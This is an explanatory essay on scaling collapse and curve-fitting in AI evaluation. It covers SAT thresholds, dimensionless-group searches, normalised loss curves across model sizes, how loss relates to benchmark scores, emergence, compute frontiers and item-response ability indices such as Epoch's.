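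Nobody has proved what the limit is. *Threshold values of Random K-SAT from the cavity method* gives a conjectured value of about 4.267, from a heuristic calculation borrowed from physics. Lundow and Markström argue that the limit is at most 4.262 if the midpoint keeps falling as N grows. These results conflict, so there must be an error in the heuristic method, in its numerical computation, or in the assumption about the midpoint.

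When each clause has only two variables, the threshold is known to be exactly 1. Lundow and Markström fitted a quadratic in 1/N to the midpoints for formulas with 100 to 250 variables. The curve passed close to every point but predicted a threshold of 1.15. In data for formulas with up to about a million variables, the midpoint keeps falling, to about 1.01. An evaluator who had only the smaller formulas would have estimated the wrong limit despite a good fit and small error bars.

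A simple check for this problem is to drop the smallest systems and refit. *Quantum conditional mutual information as a probe of measurement-induced entanglement phase transitions* (2025) repeats its fits while raising the minimum system size and keeping the maximum at 2,048, then extrapolates the drift in the fitted values. The paper also reports that the results depend on the starting values of the search and on the data selected. An AI evaluation can be checked in the same way by dropping the smallest models or the shortest tasks. If the fitted exponent keeps changing as more are dropped, predictions beyond the tested range are unreliable.

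### Searching for groups and regimes

Finite-size scaling starts with a guess about what to plot. *Dimensionless learning based on information* (Yuan and Lozano-Durán, 2025) introduces IT-π, a method that searches for the best combination of variables instead. It uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. If a set of inputs has mutual information I with the result, no model using only those inputs can have an error below c·exp(-I), where c depends on the error measure and on how much the result varies. The factor exp(-I) is 1 for useless inputs and 0 for inputs that determine the result exactly.

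IT-π searches the dimensionless groups that the Buckingham theorem allows for those with the lowest minimum error. It ranks the groups by that error and stops adding them when another group no longer reduces the error. The ranking doesn't depend on fitting any particular kind of curve.

One test case is a wall that suddenly starts to slide at speed U beneath a still fluid. After time t, the fluid at distance y from the wall moves at speed U·erfc(ξ/2), where ξ = y/√(μt/ρ) and erfc is a standard function that here falls smoothly from 1 to 0. After four times as long, the fluid twice as far from the wall moves at the same speed. The five inputs y, t, U, μ and ρ involve three physical dimensions, so the theorem allows two independent groups. But ξ alone determines the speed as a fraction of U, so a second group can't reduce the error. Yuan and Lozano-Durán generated speeds from the formula, and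 IT-π recovered ξ from them.

To detect regimes, IT-π divides the range of the inputs into regions and computes a score for each group in each region. The score is the information that the group shares with the result, divided by the information that all the groups together share with the result. For friction between a surface and a slow-moving gas, the Reynolds number should score close to 1. At speeds where the gas is noticeably compressed, the Reynolds number's score should fall because the Mach number (flow speed divided by the speed of sound) also matters.

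Cheng and colleagues object that IT-π chooses the groups that work best for the data as a whole, then scores only those groups in a fixed number of regions, so it can miss a group that matters in only one region. Their own system, AI Buckingham, identifies regimes first. It fits a smooth surface to the data, calculates how steeply the result changes with each input at every point, and clusters points with similar slopes. It then searches each cluster separately for the groups that share the most information with the result. In a model of turbulent mixing near a wall, it found a transition regime whose main group combines the scales that govern the flow close to the wall and further out.

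Both teams demonstrated their methods on physical systems, such as fluid flow and the laser melting of metal. In AI, requiring units to cancel would rule out few combinations of variables, so the same search would have to cover many more.

### A free shift and stretch for each curve

The easiest way to produce a false common curve is to let each condition have its own shift and stretch. Suppose an evaluator fits a logistic curve to the success rates of each of ten agents, then subtracts each agent's fitted midpoint from the horizontal axis and divides by its fitted width. The ten fitted curves will coincide exactly, whatever the data, because all logistic curves have the same shape once the midpoint and width are removed. This procedure fits twenty parameters, two per agent, and leaves only the scatter of the actual results around the curve as possible evidence against a common curve.

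That scatter is a weak test, because many S-shaped curves look alike. The normal cumulative curve gives the share of a bell-shaped distribution that lies below each point x. A suitably stretched logistic curve, 1/(1+exp(-1.702x)), differs from it by less than 0.01 everywhere. In the lower tail, however, the ratio between the two grows quickly:

| Standard deviations below the midpoint | Normal curve | Logistic curve | Ratio |
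|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 15.4% | 0.97 |
| 2 | 2.3% | 3.2% | 1.4 |
| 3 | 0.13% | 0.60% | 4.5 |
| 4 | 0.003% | 0.11% | 35 |

If the curves describe how often an agent fails, the last row gives a failure rate of about one in 32,000 runs on the first curve and about one in 900 on the second. A company that needs fewer than one failure in 10,000 runs would accept the agent based on the first curve and reject it based on the second.

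The company could not tell from ordinary tests which curve to believe. Where the two curves are furthest apart, a tester needs about 2,200 runs at a single condition just to reduce the standard error to the size of the gap. Even with 10,000 runs, the number of formulas behind each point in the original 3-SAT plot, the gap is only about twice the standard error.

To test for a common curve, an evaluator should determine the shifts and stretches without using the results they are meant to explain, as Reynolds did for his pipes. If each agent needs its own midpoint and width, the evaluator can estimate them from the conditions where the agent succeeds between 20% and 80% of the time, then predict its results at the easiest and hardest conditions. It also helps to run the same procedure on simulated agents whose curves are known to have different shapes. If their results collapse just as well,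 the collapse of the real results is not evidence of a common curve.

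## Do results from models of different sizes follow one curve?

A language model's loss falls as it trains. Large and small models start and end at different losses and use very different amounts of computation, so their raw loss curves look unrelated. Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, rescaled the curves and found that those from models of different sizes then matched more closely than those from repeated runs of a single size. Test scores are harder to put on one curve because they depend on more than loss.

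### Loss curves from 10 to 80 million parameters

Qiu and colleagues trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to predict either the next token of a small generated image or the next move in a recorded chess game. They varied model size from about 10 to 80 million parameters by widening the network while keeping its depth at three blocks. They set the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters, using μP, a set of rules for adjusting it as networks get wider.

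Each model size also needed its own length of training. Qiu and colleagues estimated the compute-optimal number of training tokens, t*, as a power law in the number of parameters, p. Training for t* tokens gives the lowest loss for the compute used. The team used five random seeds, which vary choices such as a run's starting weights.

They then rescaled both axes. The horizontal axis became x, the fraction of the run completed. The vertical axis became the normalised loss,

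(L(x) - L0) / (L(1) - L0),

where L0 is an estimated floor, the loss that would remain with unlimited compute. A normalised loss of 1.5 means that the model is 1.5 times as far above the floor as it will be at the end.

Every normalised curve ends at 1 by construction, so only the shape before that point is evidence of a collapse. At each point along the curves, Qiu and colleagues measured how much the normalised loss varied across sizes and seeds, relative to its average. They compared this with how much the loss above the floor varied between seeds at a single size. With a constant learning rate, the two were about equal for most of training. When the learning rate decayed to zero, the variation across sizes and seeds fell below the variation between seeds at a single size, in some cases for the whole second half of training.

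The agreement can be this tight because each run's loss is divided by its own final loss. A run with above-average loss halfway through usually still has above-average loss at the end. If its loss above the floor is 2% higher than average at the halfway point and 1.8% higher at the end, the division leaves an error of only about 0.2%. A falling learning rate helps because late training steps then add little new noise. Dividing by the average final loss for that model size would bring back the full seed noise. The tight agreement therefore shows that the curves have the same shape, but it doesn't let anyone predict a run's final loss that precisely in advance.

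### Why model size cancels out

Qiu and colleagues explain the collapse with a formula of the same form as Chinchilla's,

L = L0 + t^(-μ) + p^(-ν),

where t is the number of training tokens, t^(-μ) is the data term, p^(-ν) is the model term, and the units absorb any constant factors.

Compute is proportional to t times p, so at fixed compute, adding 1% more parameters means using about 1% fewer tokens. This lowers the model term by ν% of its value and raises the data term by μ%. At the best split the two changes cancel, so μ t*^(-μ) = ν p^(-ν). The data term at the end of training is therefore r = ν/μ times the model term for every model size.

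After a fraction x of the run, the model has seen only x t* tokens, so its data term is x^(-μ) times its final value. The normalised loss is

(r x^(-μ) p^(-ν) + p^(-ν)) / (r p^(-ν) + p^(-ν)) = (r x^(-μ) + 1) / (r + 1).

The number of parameters cancels out, so when r = 1 and μ = 0.5, a model of any size has a normalised loss of 5.5 after a hundredth of training and 1.5 after a quarter.

The cancellation only requires the ratio of the two terms to be the same for every size. If a laboratory trained every model on three times its compute-optimal number of tokens, the curves would still coincide, though on a different common curve. A collapse is therefore evidence that the models were scaled consistently, but not that each one made the best use of its compute.

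Curves from models of different sizes stop matching if the amount of data grows too fast with model size. Suppose μ and ν are both 0.5, so that t* should grow in proportion to p, but a laboratory makes it grow as p^1.2. If the smallest model gets the right amount of data, one eight times as large gets about 50% too much. Its normalised loss after a quarter of training is 1.45 instead of 1.5, about 3% lower. The mistake is easier to see in the shape of the curve than in the final loss, which is only about 0.5% further above the floor than the best achievable with the same compute.

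Qiu and colleagues saw this effect when they raised the exponent for the chess models from its estimated best value of 1.02 to 1.2. The larger models' curves shifted down, away from the smaller models' curves. In a separate set of simpler networks of different sizes, they replaced the μP rules with one learning rate for all widths. The normalised curves separated even at small sizes, where the final losses were almost the same as under μP.

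The formula doesn't fit the loss curves when the learning rate decays, so their collapse needs a further explanation. Each training step uses a random sample of data, which adds noise and raises the loss by an amount proportional to the current learning rate. Qiu and colleagues measured this noise and found that its ratio to the loss above the floor depended on the fraction of training completed but hardly on model size. Changing the learning-rate schedule should therefore multiply the loss above the floor by nearly the same factor at every size, which preserves the collapse. They used the measured noise and one fitted constant to convert the curves for a constant learning rate into accurate predictions for several other schedules, model sizes and training lengths. These predictions support the proposed mechanism as well as the fit, although the power laws remain unexplained.

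### Larger models

The models in this ladder were tiny by current standards. Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling with Collapse*, looked for the same agreement in language models with about 100 million to 3.9 billion parameters. They found it when models of different sizes had the same learning-rate schedule, the same number of training tokens per parameter, and the same value of a quantity they call the AdamW timescale.

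AdamW is a standard training algorithm. The parameters it produces behave like a running average of recent updates, and the timescale τ is roughly the fraction of the whole run over which that average extends:

τ = B/(ηλD).

Here B is the number of tokens per training step, D is the total number of tokens, η is the learning rate, and λ is the weight decay, which steadily shrinks the parameters. When Bergsma and colleagues varied η, λ and B in turn for a model with 610 million parameters, runs with the same τ had loss curves of very similar shape. Doubling B has about the same effect on the shape as halving λ. Much like the Reynolds number for flow in pipes, τ combines several settings into one dimensionless quantity that contains no fitted constant. But τ governs only the shape of the curve, not the final loss.

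Meta's Llama-2 models differ from one another in both τ and tokens per parameter, and their normalised curves don't coincide. Bergsma and colleagues trained their own family, Celerity, with both settings matched across model sizes. At 80 tokens per parameter, the curves for 300 million to 3.9 billion parameters agreed closely. At 20, the curves deviated slightly early in training, which the team attributes to differences in the length of learning-rate warmup. At 234, the larger models departed from the common curve late in training because their loss on the training data fell unusually fast, while their loss on held-out text stayed in line with projections.

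The agreement at 80 tokens per parameter, four times the usual compute-optimal ratio, confirms that a collapse doesn't require compute-optimal training. *Abra* (2026) reports a similar collapse for diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. After the first 15% of training, the curves for different sizes differed by no more than the noise between seeds. *Abra* infers that the models are compute-optimal or nearly so, but training all of them too long by the same factor could produce the same result.

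Bergsma and colleagues also got their best agreement without subtracting a floor, which the derivation doesn't explain. Suppose the floor is 1.5 and two models finish with losses of 2.5 and 2.0. If both have a normalised loss of 1.5 after subtracting the floor, a quarter of the way through training, their raw losses at that point are 3.0 and 2.25. Dividing these by the final losses gives 1.2 and 1.125, so the curves should no longer match. Qiu and colleagues did find that the agreement disappeared when they subtracted a value far from the estimated floor. The larger experiments therefore confirm that loss curves can share a shape, but they don't confirm the exact formula for it.

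The team training a Celerity model with 1.8 billion parameters used the common curve to find a fault. The raw loss rose visibly only after 90% of the run, but when the team compared the run with the normalised curve of a smaller model, they saw that the problem had begun near 60%, when they had restarted the job on a new set of machines. They traced it to a numerical error in the code that computes the loss. After they fixed the error and restarted from an earlier point, the run followed the reference curve closely.

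Bergsma and colleagues also fitted a formula for the normalised curves to models with 111 million parameters, then used it to choose the weight decay for larger models from partial runs. Their choices after 30% of training for a 1.7-billion-parameter model and 10% for a 3.3-billion-parameter model were nearly as good as the best settings found by training to the end. For the 1.7-billion-parameter model, choosing the run with the lowest loss so far did not work.

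*Scaling and Transferability of Annealing Strategies in Large Language Model Training* (2025) instead includes model size as an input to a formula for the whole loss curve. The formula fits models with 50 million to 1.5 billion parameters with an average error below 2%. But loss changes slowly with model size. In the fit by Kaplan and colleagues, doubling the number of parameters lowers the loss by only 5%, so a 2% error in loss is equivalent to changing the model's size by about 30%.

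### Poor tuning and scarce data

Even final losses may not follow one curve if the smaller models are badly tuned. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted a scaling law to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested it on models with up to 268 million. They tried random combinations of training settings at each size and kept the best. With four combinations per size, they saw no law, and with 16 they still couldn't estimate one reliably. A law appeared with 64, but they needed 256 to make accurate predictions for the larger models.

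The smallest models needed the most tuning. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Four random tries therefore have a 28% chance of finding a near-best setting for the smaller model and a 73% chance for the larger one. An evaluator who tries the same small number of settings at each size will tend to underestimate the small models and exaggerate the benefit of scale. The choice of which parameters to count made little difference to the fit, although it contributed to the disagreement between Kaplan's results and Chinchilla's.

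The relationship between model size and loss may change when data is scarce. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) proposes a loss formula in which, for any fixed amount of data, the best achievable loss gets worse once the model exceeds a critical size, even with unlimited compute. In the Chinchilla formula, a larger model trained on the same data always has a lower loss. The two formulas agree near the compute-optimal sizes when data is plentiful, so those results alone wouldn't show which formula to use when data is scarce.

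### Does loss determine test scores?

People choose models for what they can do, so a common curve for loss is most useful if loss also predicts test scores. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues claimed that it does. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, and tested copies saved throughout training on 12 benchmarks. On each benchmark, the scores of all three sizes fell on one curve when plotted against loss.

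Du and colleagues also trained 28 models from scratch, with 300 million to 6 billion parameters and on 33 billion to 500 billion tokens, and their scores largely fell on common curves too. Models with equal losses scored about the same, whether they were small and trained for a long time or large and trained briefly.

Du and colleagues' evidence that models of different sizes follow one curve was mostly visual. They report strong correlations between loss and score, but a correlation can be strong even if each size follows a slightly different curve. Unlike Qiu and colleagues, they didn't compare the gaps between sizes with the noise between repeated runs. They also found an exception in published results for Meta's LLaMA models. Early in training, the 65-billion-parameter model scored worse than smaller models with the same loss, possibly because of how Meta smoothed the curves.

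Du and colleagues kept the training text fixed, and later work shows how much this matters. *LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 6,000 saved copies of models, changing one factor at a time. It measured validation loss on ordinary text and test loss on the correct answers to benchmark questions. Changing the model's size, the length of text it could read at once, or the optimisation settings hardly moved the curve relating the two losses. Changing how the text was split into tokens, or switching from a Llama transformer to Mamba, a very different architecture, usually made only a small difference. Changing the training text moved the curve substantially.

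The table shows some of their results for models with about 420 million parameters, trained on either FineWeb-Edu (web text selected for its educational content) or C4 (a more general collection of web text).

| Model and training text | Average validation loss | Average test loss | Test loss on MMLU | Test loss on HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, FineWeb-Edu | 3.58 | 4.04 | 2.24 | 3.02 |
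| Mamba, FineWeb-Edu | 3.63 | 3.88 | 2.14 | 3.01 |
| Llama, C4 | 3.58 | 4.78 | 5.33 | 2.95 |
| Mamba, C4 | 3.61 | 4.75 | 5.04 | 2.94 |

The two Llama models have the same average validation loss, but their average test losses differ by 0.74. The model trained on educational text does far better on MMLU, a collection of exam questions, and slightly worse on HellaSwag, which asks how an everyday scene is likely to continue. So loss alone doesn't determine the results. As with rough pipes, there is a separate curve for each training text. Engineers can interpolate between the curves for two pipes because roughness is a single measurable height, but no single number describes a training text, so evaluators can't interpolate between the curves for two texts in the same way.

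In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie and colleagues assume that models with equal loss are equally capable only if they were trained on the same data. This assumption is useful for comparing model designs, but it doesn't help a buyer compare models from companies that train on different data.

Even when models of different sizes share a curve, it may be hard to extrapolate. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues. Performance followed a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss on only 18 of them (39%), which would let researchers predict a large model's results from those of small models. On the other tasks, performance was too noisy, showed no trend, got worse as loss fell, changed direction, or improved suddenly.

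This finding is compatible with Du and colleagues' result. On four of their 12 benchmarks, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then rose. Models of all sizes followed this curve, but a straight line fitted to the flat part would have predicted no improvement. The 39% figure measures how often a simple extrapolation is justified in one collection of tasks and models.

The choice of validation text can also change the conclusion. Lourie, Hu and Cho used the question-answering benchmark CoQA to compare models trained on two text collections, C4 and RedPajama. The RedPajama models did better when the models were matched by loss on C4, but the C4 models did better when they were matched by loss on a collection of computer code.

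They then compared Gadre's results with those of a second research group on ten tasks that both used. On CommonsenseQA, performance rose and fell as loss decreased in one study but followed a clean trend in the other. The studies differed in model architecture and number of answer choices, among other things. On BoolQ, the second group's models showed no trend, but their losses covered only a narrow range, and a trend appeared across Gadre's wider range. An evaluator who finds no relation between loss and performance should therefore check how wide a range of losses the models cover before concluding that there is none.

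### Why test scores can seem to jump

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so nobody could predict it by extrapolating from small models. In 2023 Schaeffer and colleagues argued that the apparent jumps in ability came from the choice of metric, since many benchmarks give no credit for nearly correct answers.

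Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if all ten are right. If the model's loss on each token is l, it gets each token right with probability exp(-l) and the whole answer right with probability exp(-10l). In the following table, the loss halves at each step, as it would under a power law without a floor if compute grew by the same factor each time.

| Loss per token | Each token right | Whole answer right |
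|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 45% | 0.03% |
| 0.4 | 67% | 1.8% |
| 0.2 | 82% | 14% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 37% |
| 0.05 | 95% | 61% |

On a test of 100 questions, the first model would probably get none right and the second about two. The ability would seem to appear at the third step, although the loss had been falling steadily from the start. As with np for an agent that makes errors at a fixed rate, the score depends on a single product, here the loss per token times the number of tokens. Longer answers therefore move the apparent jump to better models. (Repeated attempts have the opposite effect, because one success is then enough.)

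Some jumps remain when the metric changes. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions is also all-or-nothing, so Du and colleagues repeated their analysis of MMLU and the Chinese exam benchmark C-Eval with the probability the model assigned to the correct option. This probability can rise gradually, but it also stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2.

They also used the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities for all the options, so lower is better. A model that always gives each of four options a probability of 25% scores 0.75, and the models were no better than that until they reached the threshold. Their scores did improve before the threshold, but that doesn't necessarily support the metric explanation. A model that is confident in random answers scores 1.5, so it can improve a great deal by becoming less confident, without learning any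 answers.

Some jumps also have a structural cause. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) studies a retrieval problem that a transformer can solve at a given difficulty only if it has a minimum number of layers. Making a shallower network wider doesn't help, so the limit comes from its depth rather than its size or loss. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that gradual metrics smooth out some jumps while others remain. In one remaining pattern, training runs that differ only in their random seed split into two groups, one that acquires the ability and one that doesn't. The average score can then rise smoothly with size even though no individual model improves smoothly.

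### Compute and attainable scores

Someone planning to train a model usually knows the compute budget but not the eventual loss. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) therefore related compute directly to test scores, using results for about 5,000 existing models and 2,400 that they tested themselves. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) instead links compute to test scores through an ability score built from many benchmarks.

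Models with the same pretraining compute can have very different scores, partly because developers train them further in different ways. Zhang and colleagues therefore estimated a boundary that 98% of models should score below, instead of fitting the average. The boundary is an S-shaped curve in the logarithm of pretraining compute, and it is meant to show the score a developer could reach with good current methods.

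To test whether the boundary holds over time, they divided models released up to March 2025 into four periods, fitted the boundary in one period and checked it in the next. The table gives the estimated boundaries at 10^24 FLOP and the test results.

| Benchmark | Main content | Boundary at 10^24 FLOP | In the next period |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBH | Varied reasoning tasks | 70% | Stable |
| GPQA | Advanced science questions | 42% | Stable |
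| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge from many fields | 56% | Stable |
| MUSR | Reasoning about long stories | 54% | Stable |
| IFEval | Following instructions | 83% | Some early drift |
| MATH Lvl 5 | Hard competition mathematics | 54% | Drifted upward |

"Stable" means that the share of new models below the old boundary was within two percentage points of the intended 98%. This standard is looser than it seems, because an error of two points can mean that 4% of new models exceed the boundary instead of 2%, twice as many as intended. Across all six benchmarks, the average error was 2.2 points for the S-shaped curve and 3.6 points for a constant that ignored compute. The test also covered only amounts of compute that appeared in both periods, so it provides little evidence about extrapolation to larger amounts.

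A harder test used the 2,400 additional models, released between April 2024 and March 2026. On most benchmarks, the best new results were still below the boundaries fitted to the older results. The main exceptions were on MATH Lvl 5, where the boundary rose mostly among models with a lot of pretraining compute.

Zhang and colleagues also estimated how the boundary changed for models with 13 billion parameters. Between the earliest and latest models in the data, it rose from 3% to 94% on MATH Lvl 5 and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. The MMLU-Pro increase doesn't necessarily contradict a stable boundary, because this estimate held the number of parameters fixed rather than compute. Developers could have raised the scores by training models of the same size on more data. The two analyses also cover different periods, and small changes from one quarter to the next can add up over several years.

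The drift seems to depend on how much a model gains after pretraining. Zhang and colleagues found that models with only pretraining scored close to the boundary on MMLU-Pro. On MATH Lvl 5 and IFEval, the two benchmarks that drifted, these models scored well below it. Developers can raise those scores by improving later training, without more pretraining compute, so a boundary based on pretraining compute alone becomes outdated.

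## Can ability and difficulty scores summarise benchmark results?

Compute can predict scores only for models whose developers disclose it, and many don't. Item response theory needs only test results. It estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each question, then predicts every result from the difference between the two. Psychologists developed it for human exams, in which students may answer different questions.

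### Ability minus difficulty

Truong, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Scaling Laws*, describe the simplest version of the theory. A model answers a question correctly with probability

P = 1/(1 + exp(-(θ - z))),

where θ is the model's ability and z is the question's difficulty. The logit of the success rate is therefore θ - z.

A model with an ability of 1 answers a question with a difficulty of 0 correctly 73% of the time. Its success rate falls to 50% at a difficulty of 1 and 27% at a difficulty of 2. A model with an ability of 3 has a success rate of 73% at a difficulty of 2, because its ability again exceeds the difficulty by 1. If the formula is right, the success rates for all models and questions fall on one S-shaped curve when plotted against ability minus difficulty (θ - z).

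The formula also predicts results that nobody has measured. Suppose an evaluator has an easy and a hard set of questions, and that all questions within a set are equally difficult. Model A gets 80% of the easy set and 50% of the hard set, so its odds of success are 4 to 1 and 1 to 1. Model B gets 50% of the easy set, so its odds there are 1 to 1. The formula requires the ratio between the two models' odds to be the same on every question, so B's odds on the hard set should be 1 to 4, or 20%. If B actually gets 35%, and the sets are large enough to rule out chance, then at least one assumption is wrong.

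Truong and colleagues studied 6,612 saved copies of models and 37,682 questions, which makes about 249 million possible combinations. The formula could describe all of them with about 44,000 numbers, one for each copy and one for each question.

### What the common curve requires

Using θ - z alone assumes that every question separates strong models from weak ones equally sharply. When this is false, analysts give each question a discrimination factor d and replace θ - z with d(θ - z). If d is high, the probability of a correct answer rises from near 0 to near 1 over a narrow range of ability.

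The research institute Epoch AI uses the same formula for whole benchmarks, with a slope in place of d. In an example from its *Methodology*, WeirdML (unusual machine-learning problems) and ARC-AGI (abstract visual puzzles) have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes.

| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ability 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ability 145 | 49% | 48% |
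| Expected score at ability 150 | 59% | 72% |
| Ability points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

A model with an ability of 140 scores higher on WeirdML than on ARC-AGI, but a model with an ability of 150 scores higher on ARC-AGI. Ability minus difficulty therefore doesn't determine the score. Multiplying the difference by each benchmark's slope puts both benchmarks on one curve, but this agreement is weaker evidence because each benchmark then needs its own fitted slope as well as its own fitted difficulty.

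A benchmark can have a shallow slope because its questions vary in difficulty, even if each one discriminates well. Suppose the formula holds exactly for every question in a benchmark, and all the questions have a discrimination factor of 1, but half have a difficulty of -2 and half have a difficulty of 2. A model with an ability of 2 gets 98% of the first half and 50% of the second, so it scores 74%. If every question had a difficulty of 0, it would score 88%. A model with an ability of 0 would score 50% in either case, so the benchmark with mixed difficulties has the shallower slope.

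The other assumption is that only one ability matters. If so, and if all slopes are positive, the model with the higher ability should do better on every benchmark. If one model repeatedly wins on code and the other on images, no choice of difficulties and positive slopes can make the formula fit.

The formula also implies that two agents with equal ability have equal success rates on every task. Suppose a test contains equal numbers of easy and hard tasks. Agent A completes 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones, while agent B completes 60% and 40%. Both average 50%, but A is the better choice for easy work and B for hard work. Adding a discrimination factor for each task can't reproduce this, because agents with equal ability would still have equal success rates on any given task. Giving each agent its own slope would fit the results, but a single ability score would then not be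 enough to choose between them.

### The zero and the unit

Ability scores have an arbitrary zero and unit. Adding 10 to every ability and difficulty doesn't change the differences between them, so every prediction stays the same. Multiplying abilities and difficulties by 10 and dividing the slopes by 10 also leaves every prediction unchanged, because the slope times the difference is dimensionless.

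Analysts have to choose the scale's zero and unit. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, gave the language benchmark WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, which put GPT-5 at 2.65. Epoch AI now fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Calling GPT-5 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet would be meaningless, just as 15°C isn't 50% hotter than 10°C. But if one model scores twice as far above Claude 3.5 Sonnet as another, that ratio of differences stays the same with any zero and unit.

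Whether two intervals on an ability scale count as equal depends on the curve the model assumes. Epoch AI describes its scale as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. The forum post *General capability* objects that modelling assumptions determine these intervals, as they do for IQ. An analyst could replace every ability and difficulty score with its exponential and rewrite the formula to give exactly the same predictions. No benchmark result could then show which scale was right, even though steady progress on the old scale would look like accelerating progress on the new one.

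### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Ho and colleagues built the original version of the Epoch Capabilities Index from 1,324 scores, covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks. More than four-fifths of the 6,802 possible scores were missing. The method handles these gaps by using models tested on several benchmarks to link those benchmarks.

For example, suppose an old model scores 50% on an easy benchmark, a newer one scores 88% on it and 50% on a hard benchmark, and the newest scores 88% on the hard benchmark. With slopes of 1, each model is 2 units of ability above the one before. The newest is therefore 4 units above the oldest, although the two took no benchmark in common, and should score 98% on the easy one. Ho and colleagues fitted all the results at once by least squares, which minimises the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores. They excluded models with results on three or fewer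 benchmarks.

The index now uses 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Epoch AI has replaced least squares with a Bayesian method, which gives a range of plausible values for each model. To qualify for the index, a model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% after scores are adjusted to put benchmarks on a common range. Scores near either end are of little use for estimating ability, because a wide range of abilities would produce them.

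In July 2026, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reported index values of 159 for Claude Opus 5 and 161 for Claude Fable 5. If Opus 5 scores 50% on a benchmark, Fable 5's two-point advantage should bring it to about 60% if the benchmark has ARC-AGI's slope, but only 54% if it has WeirdML's. The advantage may not be real, since Epoch AI's 90% interval for OpenAI's earlier model o1, from 140.9 to 143.7, is wider than two points.

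Epoch AI also calculates separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. Both Claude models scored 161 on the software index. These indices use the same scale as the general score, so Opus 5 performs on software tasks like a typical model with a general score of 161, but does less well on other tasks.

The trend in the index can be used to predict scores on individual benchmarks. Epoch AI found that the best index score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, the best models would need about 11 months to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI and about two and a half years on WeirdML. This assumes that new models improve on both benchmarks as past models did.

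### How well one number fits

Ho and colleagues compared the scores in their data with those given by the fitted formula. The formula accounted for an average of 81% of the variation between models on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, and 71% on benchmarks with more than 25. Since the abilities and difficulties were estimated partly from these scores, both figures measure fit, not how well the formula would predict new scores.

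As a separate check, Ho and colleagues fitted a relationship between ability and the logarithm of the time horizon on about 60% of the models and validated it on the rest. Ability accounted for 85% of the variation in the time horizon, compared with 75% for scores on the science test GPQA Diamond and a median of 62% for 18 individual benchmarks. Combining benchmarks therefore predicted the time horizon better than most individual benchmarks did. However, newer models tend to have both higher abilities and longer time horizons, so some of the agreement may reflect their release dates.

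The residuals vary systematically with the company that made the model and the kind of task. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix faults in real software, the formula predicts too low a score for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and too high a score for Gemini 2.0 Flash. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models do worse than predicted and Gemini models do better.

Ho and colleagues cite Greg Burnham, who analysed almost the same data and found that two dimensions explain most of the variation. The first resembles general ability. He named the second "Claudiness", a combination of strong coding with weaker vision and mathematics that is common among Claude models.

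The index also depends on how people divide questions into benchmarks. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves roughly doubles its weight, although the questions and answers stay the same. They suspect that the index overestimates the difficulty of new benchmarks. Few models do well on these at first, so most scores lie on the flat lower part of the curve, where the data barely determine the curve's midpoint.

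### Predicting ability from compute

Once models have ability scores, an analyst can study how those scores change with training compute. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* did this in 2024, using published results instead of training new models. Its main analysis covered eight benchmarks and 77 models from 21 families. A family, such as Llama-2, is a set of models that differ in size but share a training method.

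The study used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that varies most among models, then the combination that captures the most remaining variation, and so on. The first component, roughly an average of all the benchmarks, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation. The second gave most weight to mathematics and coding, and the third to programming. Together, the three accounted for about 97% of the variation.

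Within each model family, the first component rose linearly with the logarithm of compute, but the lines differed because some families turned compute into benchmark performance more efficiently. Predicting success on a new task then requires only one curve, shared by all families, that relates success to the components. The study reports that data from models weaker than GPT-3.5 precisely predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent. It also suggests that testing 10 to 20 well-chosen models is enough to make a prediction for a new benchmark.

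*Sloth*, by Maia Polo, Somerstep and colleagues (2024), uses parameter count and training tokens as separate inputs instead of combining them into compute. It assumes that a few hidden skills, such as reasoning and following instructions, determine scores on 12 benchmarks. All model families share these skills, but some acquire them more efficiently. Results from other families help determine how skills grow with size, so a developer needs fewer models from a new family to predict the scores of its larger models.

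Truong and colleagues analyse individual questions and give each model a single ability score. They found that ability rises linearly with the logarithm of compute. They calculate a model's benchmark score by averaging its predicted success rates on the questions. With this approach, evaluators can test a new model on fewer questions by choosing each one based on the model's previous answers.

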